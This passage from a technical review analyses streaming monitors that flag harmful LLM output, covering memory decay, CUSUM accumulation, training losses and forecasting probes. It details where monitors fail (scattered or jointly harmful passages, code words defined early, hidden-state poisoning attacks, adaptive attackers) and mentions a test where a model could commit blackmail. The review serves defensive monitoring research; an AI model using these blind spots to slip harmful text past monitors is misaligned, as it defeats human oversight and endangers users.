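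Both papers measured how the memory affects F1 for the verdict at the last token and for a verdict that flags the response if any token triggers the monitor. Replacing a token-by-token classifier with Kelp's recurrent memory raised last-token F1 on the WildGuard test set from 24 to 84, but any-token F1 only from 50 to 51. On another test set, S-Eval, any-token F1 rose from 78 to 90. The equivalent change in ADTGuard raised last-token F1 from 88 to 93 and any-token F1 from 86 to 87.5. Memory is most useful when the monitor must still give the right verdict at the end of the response. It matters less for a live monitor, which can stop the response as soon as it reads the harmful passage.

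The finished ADTGuard had almost equal last-token and any-token F1 on S-Eval (93.7 and 93.6). Its state may have retained early evidence until the end, or most harmful responses may still have been harmful when they ended. Neither paper reports a test that would distinguish these explanations by varying the distance between a harmful passage and the end of the response.

### How far back a memory can reach

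In any monitor with a fixed linear update, sₜ = Asₜ₋₁ + Bxₜ, a token from k steps back contributes AᵏBxₜ₋ₖ to the current state. The eigenvalues of the matrix A are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks the state along particular directions, and the spectral radius ρ is the largest of their absolute values. When ρ is below 1, a token's contribution eventually fades at least as fast as ρᵏ, apart from a constant factor. The moving average is the simplest case, with ρ = 1 − α.

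The table shows how much of a token's contribution remains if it shrinks by exactly ρ at each step. The last column uses the distance between the first and last passages in the earlier pottery example, counting each word as one token.

| Spectral radius | Half-life in tokens | Left after 100 tokens | Left after 1,100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.882 (the 16-token average) | 5.5 | 0.0004% | practically nothing |
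| 0.98 | 34 | 13% | practically nothing |
| 0.99 | 69 | 37% | 0.002% |
| 0.999 | 693 | 90% | 33% |

Bonetto (2026), in *SpectralGuard*, turns this decay into an upper bound on the memory horizon of state-space models:

H ≤ ln(κ‖s₀‖ / (ε√λ)) / ln(1/ρ)

Here ‖s₀‖ is the size of the early state, and √λ measures how much later input can add to the state. The tolerance ε is the smallest ratio of old signal to new input that still counts as remembered. The constant κ depends on A and equals 1 when A is diagonal, as it is in ADTGuard. The numerator grows only with the logarithm of the early signal, so making early evidence a thousand times stronger adds 6.9 to the numerator, which extends the bound by about 340 tokens at ρ = 0.98.

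If ‖s₀‖ equals √λ, κ is 3 and ε is one in 100,000, the bound at ρ = 0.98 is about 620 tokens. Bonetto gives 1.17 million tokens for the same ρ and κ, which the formula does not produce with any realistic values of the other quantities. That figure also conflicts with Bonetto's own estimate of about 1,150 tokens at ρ = 0.99, since lowering ρ to 0.98 should roughly halve the horizon.

Bonetto warns that real horizons are about 1,000 tokens or fewer, far below the 1.17 million figure. The bound assumes a constant spectral radius, but in these models the radius changes with every token. Later inputs also interfere with what the state already holds, and a task may need more separate facts than the state can store. The bound can therefore show that a monitor must have lost early evidence, but not that it has kept any.

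Bonetto tested whether a 130-million-parameter version of Mamba, a state-space language model, could recall paired items after a stretch of other text. Accuracy was above 80% when the spectral radius was at least 0.95 and below 30% when it was under 0.85. Bonetto also forced the radius down and presents the resulting failures as evidence that a low radius causes poor recall. But capping the radius at 0.99 in every layer reduced accuracy from 100% to zero, as did capping it at 0.5. If shorter memory were the cause, the 0.99 cap should have done much less damage than the 0.5 cap, so the intervention may have disrupted the model in some other way.

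Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) found in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* that some inputs can shorten the memory of a state-space language model. SpectralGuard, a detector for such inputs, tracks the spectral radius in all 24 layers of the small Mamba model and raises an alarm when the pattern looks abnormal. On 500 prompts, half of them adversarial, it had a recall of 98% and a false positive rate of 6%. Against attackers who knew how it worked, recall fell to 80% and the false positive rate rose to 10%.

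A version that monitored only one layer caught 70% of adversarial prompts but also flagged 67% of innocent ones. The average radius in that layer was about 0.909 for both groups, so it barely distinguished them. The adversarial prompts in that test were shuffled words and the innocent ones were Wikipedia sentences. If the 24-layer test used the same material, its detector may have partly learned to recognise scrambled text.

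These studies concern the memory of the language model itself. No published attack appears to target the memory of a recurrent output monitor, so it is unknown how well such a monitor would resist one. *TrajGuard* (2026) describes a monitor that follows the language model's internal states during generation, and lists an adversary with full access to the defence as an open challenge.

### What fading removes

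Fading memory helps when the harmful content is late and dense, because a moving average has already discarded nearly all of the harmless text before it. A passage that is long enough and scores high enough will trigger such a monitor wherever it appears in the response.

It does much worse with weak or scattered evidence, because an average can never exceed the highest score that goes into it. If forty passages each score −0.5, the moving average stays at −0.5 or below, no matter how many more follow. It also misses the earlier example of 50 harmful pairs of tokens spread over 2,000 tokens. Each pair raises the average from −2 to about −0.7, and the 38 harmless tokens before the next pair bring it back almost to −2.

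Fading can also remove the context that gives later text its meaning. Suppose a response explains early on that "the blue jar" will stand for a dangerous chemical, then uses the phrase 1,000 tokens later. A monitor that no longer holds the explanation will take the phrase literally and miss the harm. Conversely, if the opening makes clear that a threat comes from a character in a play, a monitor that has lost the opening may stop an innocent response.

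Monitors that read the writing model's activations have some protection against this. If that model is a transformer, it can attend to all the earlier text at every token, so its activations at token 1,500 may contain information about token 100. A probe whose own average has a half-life of 5.5 tokens could then still react to the blue jar. A separate recurrent monitor that receives only the text doesn't have access to those activations. The protection is uncertain, though, because the writing model computes its activations to predict the next token, and they may not contain a readable record of harm. *Kelp* makes a similar point in arguing against relying on the last token's activations alone.

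The same issue affects the user's prompt. Kelp and ADTGuard summarise the prompt once and use the summary as the starting state. If the state shrank by 1% per token, only 0.004% of that summary would remain after 1,000 tokens. By then, the monitor would depend almost entirely on the writing model's activations for information about the user's request.

### Adding evidence up with CUSUM

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a rule for detecting that a stream of measurements has changed. E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 in *Continuous Inspection Schemes*, and it is now standard in quality control. Applied to token scores, it is

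Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − r)

The monitor raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold h. The reference value r is the score at which a token counts neither for nor against harm. A common choice is halfway between the average innocent and harmful scores. In the toy example, that gives r = 1, so each innocent token lowers the sum by 3 and each harmful token raises it by 3. With a threshold of 10, the monitor raises the alarm at the fourth harmful token.

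The floor at zero lets the rule detect late harm. Without it, 1,900 innocent tokens would bring the sum down to −5,700, and it would take more than 1,900 harmful tokens to bring it back up. With the floor, the sum is never below zero when the harmful passage begins, however long the innocent opening is.

After the onset, the sum rises on average by the mean harmful score minus r at each token. The delay before the alarm is roughly the threshold divided by this average rise, called the drift. With a threshold of 10 and a drift of 0.05 per token, the alarm takes about 200 tokens. If the harmful passage is only 60 tokens long, the sum rises by about 3 and then falls, and the monitor never stops the response. Accumulation can therefore detect weak evidence, but only over many tokens, and the user reads the text in the meantime.

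CUSUM can catch both patterns that the moving average misses. For passages that score −0.5, setting r = −1.25, halfway to the innocent score of −2, gives a drift of 0.75 per token, so the sum reaches a threshold of 10 in 14 tokens. The 50 scattered pairs need a lower r. At r = −1.85, each pair adds 11.7 and the innocent text between pairs subtracts 5.7, so the sum reaches even a threshold of 50 at the eighth pair, about 280 tokens after the first. With r = 1, the sum would fall back to zero after every pair.

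The reference value therefore determines which patterns the monitor can detect. A low value helps it catch sparse or weak harm, but innocent text that scores slightly above average can then raise the sum too. A long, legitimate discussion of poisons might score −1.5 throughout, and with r = −1.85 it would eventually trigger an alarm. An operator could run several sums with different reference values, but each would add its own false alarms.

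Raising the threshold reduces false alarms by a much larger factor than it lengthens the delay. Suppose innocent tokens lower the sum by 0.05 on average and their scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.5. A threshold of 10 then gives a false alarm roughly every 3,000 innocent tokens. To wrongly stop only 0.05% of 1,000-token responses, the monitor must give no more than one false alarm every two million tokens. That requires a threshold of about 26, which raises the delay from 200 to about 520 tokens.

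### Why the optimality result does not carry over

In 1986, George Moustakides proved that, among all rules with the same average time between false alarms, CUSUM has the smallest worst-case detection delay. The proof assumes that the measurements are independent and that their distributions before and after the change are known. It also requires CUSUM to add up log-likelihood ratios. Each of these is the logarithm of how many times more probable a measurement is under the distribution after the change than under the one before it.

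Token scores badly violate the first assumption. When an innocent response mentions a nerve agent, the scores may stay high for a whole sentence. If that sentence has thirty tokens, CUSUM would count thirty separate pieces of evidence, although they all come from one mention. The sum then reaches the threshold on innocent text far more often than the theory predicts.

Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, measured this effect in a related problem, detecting the token at which a model starts making things up. The detector applied CUSUM to per-token scores from a recurrent network. On truthful text, the correlation between neighbouring scores was 0.94. If the scores had been independent, the threshold would have had to rise by about 2.4 to make false alarms ten times rarer. With the correlation Itkin estimated, it would have to rise by about 52.

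The standard correction for correlated scores did not work either. It predicted a delay of about 126 tokens and the formula for independent scores predicted 5.9, but Itkin observed 11.5. Itkin explains that the correction applies over long stretches of text, while the detector usually raised its alarm within the roughly 22 tokens over which its scores remained correlated.

*Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses CUSUM to decide when a model has reasoned long enough, and argues more optimistically that the theoretical guarantees remain reliable approximations when measurements depend on one another. Itkin's measurements suggest that this can't be taken for granted at the token level. It is safer to run the monitor on many complete, harmless responses and choose the threshold based on the share of them it stops. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning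 Models* (2026), which uses a similar sum to catch models stuck in repetition, also concludes that false alarm rates have to be measured.

### What accumulation adds at the level of tokens

No published monitor appears to apply CUSUM to token-level scores for harmful output. Itkin's study is the closest guide, because it compares detectors with and without accumulation at the same false alarm rate. Its test set contained 2,700 generated texts, 943 of which included a hallucination. The table shows results when each detector's threshold allowed an average of one false alarm per 100 truthful tokens.

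| Detector | Average delay when it caught the onset | Share of onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, one token at a time | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Nonlinear classifier, one token at a time | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

Most of the improvement in speed came from better token scores. Replacing the linear classifier with the nonlinear one shortened the delay by 12.9 tokens, and adding CUSUM to the nonlinear classifier shortened it by another 4.5. Replacing that classifier with the recurrent network shortened it by a further 1.9, which was within the margin of error. The fastest detector also caught the fewest onsets. When Itkin counted each missed hallucination as a delay lasting until the end of the text, the average delay was between 56 and 66 tokens.

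The theoretical minimum delay was 1.3 tokens. Lorden's bound, an older result on change detection, puts this minimum at about ln γ / D, where γ is the average number of truthful tokens between false alarms and D measures the average change in the inputs per token when the hallucination starts. D was about 3.5, but the recurrent network's scores captured only 0.78 of it. Rescaling the scores could not recover the rest, and adding inputs or changing the training objective made no measurable improvement. A designer with limited time should therefore probably improve the token scores before working on the rule that combines them.

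These results are too favourable because they allow one false alarm per 100 tokens. At that rate, a streaming monitor for harm would stop nearly every innocent response of 1,000 tokens. But the results may also be too pessimistic, because a long set of dangerous instructions would give the sum much more evidence to add up than the hallucinated spans, which averaged only about 11 tokens.

The rule Li and colleagues tested for harmful output also accumulates evidence. It stops a response once k tokens have been flagged, and unlike CUSUM's statistic, its count never falls. This suits sparse harm, since a token flagged at the start still counts 2,000 tokens later. But false flags also add up over a long response. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 0.2% of innocent tokens, independently, and the rule stops at ten flags. It would then stop about 0.005% of innocent 1,000-token responses but 54%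 of innocent 5,000-token ones. Subtracting a small reference value at every token would largely fix this, but it would also gradually discard old flags.

A trained recurrent monitor can learn a rule between these. Itkin argues that a recurrent network trained to label each token is in effect a learned CUSUM, because its state can gather evidence and its output can replace the sum. If so, Kelp and ADTGuard could learn to accumulate evidence as well as forget it. But each number in Kelp's state has a limit of about 1 or −1, so it cannot keep growing as a CUSUM does. It could still hold a count for a while if the gate stayed nearly closed between pieces of evidence.

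### Why joint harm need not add up

Accumulation helps when each passage provides a little evidence of harm, but when the harm is joint, the separate passages may provide none. If each of the four passages in the pottery guide has a 2% probability of harm by itself, each has a raw score of about −3.9. This is below every reference value used above, so each passage would lower the sum or leave it at zero.

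No choice of threshold or reference value can fix this. A second guide could contain three of the four passages and, in place of the fourth, an unrelated passage with the same score. This guide would be harmless, but its sequence of scores would be identical to that of the harmful one, so any rule that uses only the scores must give both the same verdict.

The scores themselves have to reflect the combination. If the scorer still has access to the first three passages when it processes the fourth, it can give the fourth a high score, and taking the maximum score would be enough. Detecting joint harm therefore depends on how much earlier text the scorer can access, and adding a CUSUM afterwards contributes little. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* describes a similar problem. A model stuck in a loop assigns high probability to its own repeated text, so a sum of surprising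 tokens would never reveal the loop. The method therefore needed a direct measure of repetition as well.

Adding up weak scores can also make passages look harmful together when they are not. A toxicology lecture may contain forty mildly suspicious passages that never form a usable procedure, but their scores could add up to the same total as those of forty fragments that do form one.

### Accumulating over a conversation

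CUSUM has been tested more fully on conversations in which an attacker leads a model towards a harmful answer over several turns. *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that tries to raise the alarm before the model produces the harmful answer. After each user message, and before the reply, the detector reads the activations from one layer of the target model, Qwen2.5-7B, and compresses them into 69 numbers that describe how safe the conversation looks. A small network turns these numbers into a risk score. CUSUM then adds up the risk scores, using the average score in innocent conversations as the reference value.

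If the sum is high but still below the threshold, a small transformer predicts how the 69 numbers would change over the next three turns. It does this for eight simulated futures with messages taken from attacks and eight with messages taken from innocent conversations. If the attack futures increase the sum much more than the innocent ones, the detector raises the alarm early.

Yan and colleagues measured how many turns before the first harmful reply their monitor raised the alarm, counting a reply as harmful if at least two of three safety classifiers judged it so. This lead averaged 1.11, 1.20 and 1.06 turns across three sets of conversations, and the monitor falsely flagged 7.9%, 6.6% and 8.0% of the innocent conversations. Five existing classifiers that judged each turn separately had negative leads on all three sets; that is, they usually raised the alarm after the harmful reply.

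The lead depends heavily on what counts as a harmful reply. On the main set of conversations, it was 1.54 turns if all three classifiers had to agree, but −1.53 if one was enough, which means the alarm came about a turn and a half too late. This three-turn difference is very large for conversations that averaged only about five turns. Yan and colleagues tested only one target model.

Removing CUSUM made the detector raise the alarm earlier, with a lead of 1.49 turns, and catch more attacks (93.8% instead of 88.7%), but it also increased the false positive rate from 7.9% to 13.8%. Accumulation therefore made the detector slower but less prone to false alarms, as the theory predicts. The comparison does not show whether CUSUM was better than raising the threshold on single-turn scores, because the two versions had different false positive rates. Removing the simulated futures instead of CUSUM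 reduced the lead to 0.53 turns.

The order of the turns also mattered. In a separate test, shuffling them reduced AUC from 0.908 to 0.633, and a network that judged each turn alone reached 0.517, barely better than guessing. The innocent conversations covered the same topics as the attacks, so the detector could not rely on subject matter. However, GPT-4o wrote the innocent conversations and a different system generated the attacks, so some of the difference between the two may be in style.

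Before the design could monitor a single long response, its false positive rate would have to fall and its reference value would have to rise. The false positive rate, about 8% per conversation, is well over a hundred times the 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues report for exchanges with Claude. When the reference value equals the average innocent score, innocent text doesn't tend to lower the sum, so the sum tends to grow as the text gets longer. With independent scores and a standard deviation of 0.5, it would average about 0.6 after five turns but about 18 after 2,000 tokens. A short innocent conversation would almost never reach a threshold of 10, but nearly every innocent 2,000-token response would pass it.

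## Training a detector to judge unfinished text

Itkin's results suggest that improving token scores helps more than improving the rule for combining them. The quality of the scores depends largely on training, which is difficult for streaming monitors because most training sets label whole responses, while the monitor has to judge prefixes.

### One opening, two endings

Suppose two training responses share the same first 1,600 words about glazing pottery. One then gives 400 words of dangerous instructions and is labeled 1, while the other goes on to firing temperatures and is labeled 0. Ordinary training applies each response's label at every token. If the monitor predicts a probability p of harm at some point in the shared opening, the pair adds −ln p − ln(1 − p) to the training loss there. This sum is 2.41 when p is 0.1 and falls to its minimum of 1.39 when p is 0.5, so training pushes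 the score of a harmless opening up to one half.

A score of one half is right for a monitor that predicts how the response will end, such as Sharma and colleagues' classifier, but wrong for one that reports whether harm has already begun, such as Qwen3Guard-Stream.

Late and sparse harm make the problem worse. In the harmful guide above, 80% of the words labeled 1 are harmless, and in the earlier guide with four 15-word passages, 97% are. A linear probe uses the same weights at every position, so if training raises its score on ordinary explanation in one response, the score rises on similar text in every response. The operator then has to raise the threshold to avoid false alarms, which makes the monitor miss more harm.

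### Weighting the loss towards high scores

Cunningham and colleagues changed the training loss so that a probe can give an innocent opening a low score without much penalty, even in a response labelled harmful. They first average the raw scores over the last 16 tokens, which gives a smoothed score z̄ₜ at each token t. The loss for a response with label y is then

L = Σ wₜ · BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), where wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(z̄ⱼ/τ)

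BCE, the usual loss for a yes-or-no prediction, is −ln p when the label is 1 and −ln(1 − p) when it is 0. Across the response, the weights wₜ add up to 1, and they are largest where the smoothed score is highest. The temperature τ, which was 1 in these probes, sets how strongly the weights favour high scores. A very large τ would weight all tokens equally, as in ordinary training.

In the toy example from earlier, a response has 1,900 innocent tokens with a smoothed score of −2, followed by 100 harmful tokens at +4. With equal weights, the innocent opening has 95% of the total weight and adds about 2.0 to the loss, so training pushes hard to raise its score. With the new weights, the opening has only 4.5% of the total and adds about 0.1.

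In a response labelled harmless, the same weights penalize false alarms heavily. Suppose one position out of 2,000 scores +4 and the rest score −2. With equal weights, that position adds 0.002 to the loss. With these weights it adds 0.67, more than 300 times as much. The heavier penalty suits live use, where a single flag ends the response. Cunningham and colleagues also considered weighting tokens by how far their scores are from zero in either direction, but rejected this because it would penalize the probe for confidently scoring an opening as harmless before any harm appears.

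The weights require the complete response, but only during training. In live use, the probe simply scores each token as it arrives.

The smoothing guards against isolated high activations, and it suits late harm because a 16-token window soon leaves the innocent opening behind.

The loss has two weaknesses that matter for late harm. First, dilution returns during training. If the opening in the toy example had 19,900 tokens instead of 1,900, it would have a third of the total weight, and its score would have to fall from −2 to about −4.3 to bring its share back to 4.5%. Second, the loss does little to reward early detection. Once one part of a harmful passage scores +4, a position that scores 0 has only about a fiftieth of the weight of each high-scoring one. A probe could therefore learn to react where the harm is most obvious, perhaps a hundred words after it begins.

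### What the ablation shows

To find out whether both changes were needed, Cunningham and colleagues trained probes on Claude Sonnet 4 with and without each one. They tested the probes on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They set each probe's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

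Each change alone reduced the number of attacks the probe missed, and the two together reduced it most. The combination also did better than two versions of the running maximum that Sharma and colleagues had used, including the one that introduces the maximum gradually. A window of around 16 tokens worked best, and both shorter and much longer windows did worse. The best probe, which read every layer of the model, missed about 1.4% of attacks.

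Every probe had the same refusal rate, so the comparison is fair and gives good evidence that the loss matters. It gives only indirect evidence about late harm, because the results are not broken down by where the harm begins. An attack also counted as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point, even after the harmful part. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this way of counting may underestimate how often attacks succeed. Ordinary conversations may also be too easy a test of false alarms, since the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

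### Labelling individual words

A more direct solution is to label the harmful parts of each training response. Li and colleagues did this in FineHarm, a dataset of about 29,000 responses, which they used to train the Streaming Content Monitor.

The researchers started with about 38,000 labelled responses from the WildGuard dataset and added harmful ones written by a version of Llama without safety training. Three moderation systems labelled the new responses by vote. A language model then split every response into sentences and labelled each one as harmful or harmless. The researchers kept a harmful response only if it had at least one harmful sentence, and a benign response only if it had none. Finally, they labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in harmful sentences as harmful, and all other words as harmless.

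That last step is crude, since in a harmful sentence about mixing a powder with water, it labels "water" as harmful but not "with". Li and colleagues had tried two more refined methods. One marked words to which a model without safety training assigned a much higher probability than a safety-trained model did. The other had GPT-4o-mini delete as few words as possible to make the text harmless. After checking samples by hand, they trusted neither method. Monitors trained on these labels reached average F1 scores of 89.9 and 92.8, compared with 97.9 for the grammatical rule.

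Filtering the benign responses probably makes the dataset easier than real traffic. It cut their number from 29,564 to 16,245, apparently by removing those in which the language model had labelled at least one sentence harmful. Many of the removed responses were presumably harmless answers on sensitive subjects, which are the most likely to cause false alarms. The monitor's false positive rate on real traffic is therefore likely to be higher than the 2.3% measured on this dataset.

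The monitor learns from three losses at once. One compares each token's score with its label, and another compares a verdict at the last token with the label of the whole response. The third keeps the two levels consistent:

L = −ln(1 − c + c·m)

Here c is the predicted probability that the whole response is harmful, and m is the highest token score. If c is 0.9 and m is 0.2, the loss is 1.27. If m rises to 0.95, the loss falls to 0.05. A response that the monitor classifies as harmful must therefore contain at least one token that it classifies as harmful, and that token can come early or late. Removing this loss lowered the largest monitor's recall on harmful responses from 97.2% to 92.4%.

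### Where the harmful words fall

A monitor trained mostly on early harm might learn to treat later text as safe. Li and colleagues plotted the positions of harmful words in FineHarm and found them spread roughly evenly throughout responses. They conclude that a monitor trained on FineHarm is unlikely to learn position as a shortcut.

The plot is evidence against the simplest version of the worry, since the monitor receives plenty of harmful words from late in responses. But it doesn't show where in a response the harm begins. If each response turned harmful at a random point and stayed harmful, harmful words would be about nineteen times as common in the last tenth as in the first. The plot's even spread fits better with responses in which harm starts early and recurs throughout.

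The monitor's stopping times are further evidence of this. It stopped about half of the harmful responses within the first 10% of their tokens and more than 80% within the first 30%, with an average stopping point of 18%. Harmful responses in FineHarm average about 416 words, so 10% is about 42 words. Either harm usually began almost immediately, or the monitor stopped many responses before it began. Li and colleagues present the early stops as a sign of timeliness, but they are little evidence of how the monitor would handle a response whose first thousand words are innocent. Nearly all the harmful words the monitor processed may have come after other harmful words.

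A monitor trained on FineHarm could also learn to become more suspicious as a response gets longer. The dataset's harmful responses are about twice as long as its benign ones, which average 216 words, so text several hundred words into a response is more likely to come from a harmful one. This shortcut would help the monitor catch late harm in tests but would cause false alarms in long benign responses. Plotting false alarms against position in those responses would show whether this happens.

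### Labelling only the beginning and the end

*Kelp* avoids word labels by assuming that a harmful response starts out benign and later becomes harmful. During training, the first ten tokens of every response have the label harmless, and the last ten have the label of the whole response. The tokens between them have no labels. Instead, one penalty discourages changes in the score from token to token, and another is meant to discourage the score from falling. (As printed, the formula for the second penalty discourages rises, which appears to be a sign error.)

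These penalties do not depend on where the harmful content starts. If the score rises once from −2 to +4, the changes add up to 6 whether the rise comes at token 50 or token 1,900. If it rises and falls for each of four separate passages, they add up to 48. The monitor therefore learns to keep its score high after the first harmful passage, which suits a service that stops at the first flag.

The loss helped consistently only in combination with Kelp's recurrent memory. On the WildGuard test set, adding it to the recurrent monitor raised any-token F1 from 51 to 83, but adding it to a classifier without memory lowered F1 from 50 to 41. One likely reason is that the last ten tokens of a harmful response may be a harmless closing remark. A classifier without its own memory is then trained to treat harmless remarks as harmful, whereas a recurrent monitor can learn to remember what came before.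 On S-Eval, the loss raised F1 from 90 to 92 with memory and from 78 to 85 without it.

When trained on FineHarm without its word labels, Kelp reached an average F1 of 97.6 with a single flagged token, about the same as the 97.5 of Li and colleagues' monitor. This suggests word labels add little on that dataset, though they might add more when harm is late and brief. In a 2,000-word response with one 15-word harmful passage in the middle, none of Kelp's twenty labelled tokens would fall in the passage. Kelp would have to learn from many such responses which part led to the label.

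### Forecasting instead of finding the boundary

Qwen3Guard-Stream's labels mark a boundary between safe and unsafe text. Kavumba and colleagues argue that a monitor should instead forecast how harmful the likely continuations are. A forecaster should already give a high score to the opening "To build a bomb, first you must", which a boundary detector may still label safe.

StreamGuard is a monitor trained to judge partial responses. For each partial response, four language models wrote four continuations each, and an existing classifier, Qwen3Guard, scored the 16 completed responses. The average score became the training target. If one continuation scored 1 and the rest scored 0, the target would be about 0.06. For a complete response, the target was its actual label.

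Sharma and colleagues' classifier also predicts the final outcome, but it learns from the one ending that each training response has. The two approaches have the same target on average if the sampled continuations come from the same source as the training responses, but the sampled target is much less noisy. If 10% of the endings of a given opening are harmful, a single ending gives a label of 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.3, while the average of 16 endings has a standard deviation of 0.075. This matters for long openings because hardly any of them occur twice in a training set, so a second ending like the one in the pottery example usually has to be sampled.

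The table compares the training targets for the guide that turns harmful at word 1,601.

| Training method | Word 5 | Word 1,000 | Word 1,700 | Word 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label of the whole response | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Boundary labels | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| FineHarm's word labels | 0 | 0 | 1 for nouns, verbs and adjectives | 1 for nouns, verbs and adjectives |
| Kelp | 0 | No label | No label | 1 |
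| Forecast | Probably near 0 | Probably near 0 | Near 1 | 1 |

StreamGuard did slightly better than Qwen3Guard-Stream in most tests. When both models had eight billion parameters, StreamGuard's average F1 on responses was 81.9, compared with 80.4 for Qwen3Guard-Stream. On the test with marked unsafe sentences, StreamGuard flagged 92.6% of responses by the end of the marked sentence, compared with 89.9%, and missed 4.9%, compared with 7.9%. The false positive rates on harmless responses with alarming vocabulary were almost equal, at 4.5% and 4.6%. But the marked sentence is usually the first in the response, so the timing result mostly applies to harm that starts early.

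The method used to combine the 16 scores into one target affects how cautious the monitor is. When Kavumba and colleagues used the highest score instead of the average, on-time alarms rose to 95.1%, but the false positive rate rose to 6.8% and average F1 fell to 79.0. Using the lowest score reduced the false positive rate to 4.1% but also reduced on-time alarms to 82.5%. The highest score might appeal to an operator worried about late harm because even one harmful continuation would raise the target, but it would also increase false alarms because nearly any opening on a sensitive subject has some harmful continuation.

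Two choices about the training data limit what StreamGuard can learn about late harm. To save computation, the researchers placed targets densely at the start of long responses and more sparsely afterwards. They found that performance barely changed when only about every eighth token had a target. That result may not hold for late harm, because the tests contain little of it and a 15-word passage would have only two or three targets at that spacing. The researchers also sampled continuations only for unsafe prompts, because unsafe responses in their datasets always followed unsafe prompts. The training data therefore contains no innocent-looking prompt whose long answer turns harmful.

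### Forecasting from the first ten tokens

*ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) predicts the outcome of a response after only 5 to 20 tokens. At each step, its monitor receives the words written so far, along with the 50 most likely next tokens and their probabilities. If a model writes "Sure" with a probability of 0.55 and "Sorry" has a probability of 0.40, these probabilities show that a refusal was nearly as likely. The monitor doesn't need the model's activations, so it can work with different models.

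Huang and colleagues trained the detector on 3,000 harmful prompts. For each opening, they sampled 16 continuations of up to 512 tokens. The detector learned to predict the share of these that a trained judge called unsafe. Sixteen samples were a reasonable compromise, since using 128 changed the safe-or-unsafe verdict for only 3.6% of openings.

The Brier score measures forecast error as the average squared difference between the forecast and the target. For Qwen3-8B on one dataset, ProbGuard scored 0.014 after ten tokens, compared with 0.115 for Qwen3Guard-Stream, the best existing monitor. These scores correspond to typical errors of about 0.12 and 0.34. The comparison favours ProbGuard because Qwen3Guard-Stream is meant to call an opening safe until harm appears. Most of the improvement seems to come from the training target, since a version of ProbGuard that received only the written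 tokens, without the extra probabilities, scored 0.016. The extra probabilities helped somewhat more on Llama 3, where they reduced the score from 0.029 to 0.023.

In a test with six kinds of jailbreak, stopping responses based on their first ten tokens reduced the average attack success rate from about 46% to 0.75%. The best competing monitor reduced it to 2.4%. All 200 prompts in this test were openly harmful, so a monitor that stopped almost everything would also have done well. A more basic limitation is that the first ten tokens often show whether the model is complying, which is the main information needed to forecast harm when the prompt is openly harmful.

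ProbGuard's training targets cannot reflect harm that begins much later in a response. A continuation of 512 tokens covers roughly 400 words, so no continuation sampled from the start of the pottery guide would reach word 1,601. All 16 would probably look innocent, and the target would be zero. Longer continuations would fix this but take more compute to generate. FriendliAI's *ProbGuard 0.6b*, a model card for the smallest version, recommends combining it with moderation of the response itself in high-risk uses. Detecting late harm would depend almost entirely on that second check.

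### What an innocent opening can reveal

Even a perfect forecaster is limited by the text it has received. Suppose one in every 1,000 responses with a certain kind of opening turns harmful later, and nothing in the prompt or opening distinguishes it from the other 999. The correct forecast for all 1,000 is 0.001. If the monitor stops 0.05% of the harmless responses at that point, it will on average stop 0.05% of the harmful ones too. More training cannot improve on this, because the text doesn't yet show which responses will turn harmful.

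A forecast can do better only if something before the onset helps predict what follows. The prompt may help, for instance if it asks for an innocent explanation followed by something suspicious. In that case, an exchange classifier might give a high score before the response begins, and continuations sampled from the same prompt would often turn harmful. The writing model's activations might also contain information about text it has not written yet. A probe could then raise the alarm before the harmful passage begins, with no exposure.

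In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Fomin, David and LeVi tested whether a model's internal state reveals harmful text or actions before the model produces them, rather than only describing the situation the model is in. They reported negative results on three families of models.

In one test, a direction in the activations of a Qwen coding model perfectly separated a fine-tuned version from the original (AUC 1.000). But the direction failed as a warning signal, never crossing its threshold in 143 contexts checked before the model's turn or in 342 cases where the model went on to continue an unsafe text.

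In another experiment, researchers gave Llama 3.1 the beginning of an unsafe response and trained probes on the activations at its last token. The probes identified the prompt's subject area almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.999. The best probe for predicting what the model would do next had an AUC of 0.801 and was only 5.1 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome. Probes trained on one subject area gave no improvement on another in five of six combinations.

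The third test used Gemma 3 in a scenario where the model could commit blackmail. The researchers compared two versions with the same beginning and found that the internal states were indistinguishable until the first input that differed. This is expected, because a model computes essentially the same activations when it receives identical text. Similarly, if both pottery guides came from the same model and the same prompt, any probe would give their shared opening the same score. At most, that score could reflect how likely a harmful ending was, not which of the two responses would have one.

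An AUC of 0.801 is well above chance, and Fomin and colleagues studied particular probes, not every possible training method, so these results don't rule out forecasting. They do show that a probe can easily appear to predict behaviour when it has mainly learned to recognise a topic. A monitor trained on responses with late harm could have the same problem. If most of those responses were about chemistry, it might give high scores to all chemistry lessons from the first paragraph, and this would improve its measured performance on a test set with the same imbalance.

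There is also evidence that activations can reveal some future text. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* describes probes that detect when a reasoning model has effectively settled on its answer but continues to write out its reasoning. Stopping at that point saved up to 68% of the tokens with little loss of accuracy. In these cases, though, the question was in the prompt and the model had already worked out the answer. A probe might also detect a late harmful passage early if the user clearly asks for it in the prompt. If the passage depends on which continuation the model happens to sample at word 1,600, a probe may have nothing to find at word 200.

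Researchers could separate these cases by sampling many long responses from each prompt and keeping the prompts that produce both harmful and harmless endings. If the monitor's early scores were higher for prompts that more often led to harm, within the same subject area, it would have some ability to predict harm. Its scores after the harm begins would separately test whether it can recognise harm that is already present. A monitor could predict harm poorly and still stop late harm promptly, provided that its training included harmful passages after long innocent openings.

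## Checking in segments, holding text back and escalating

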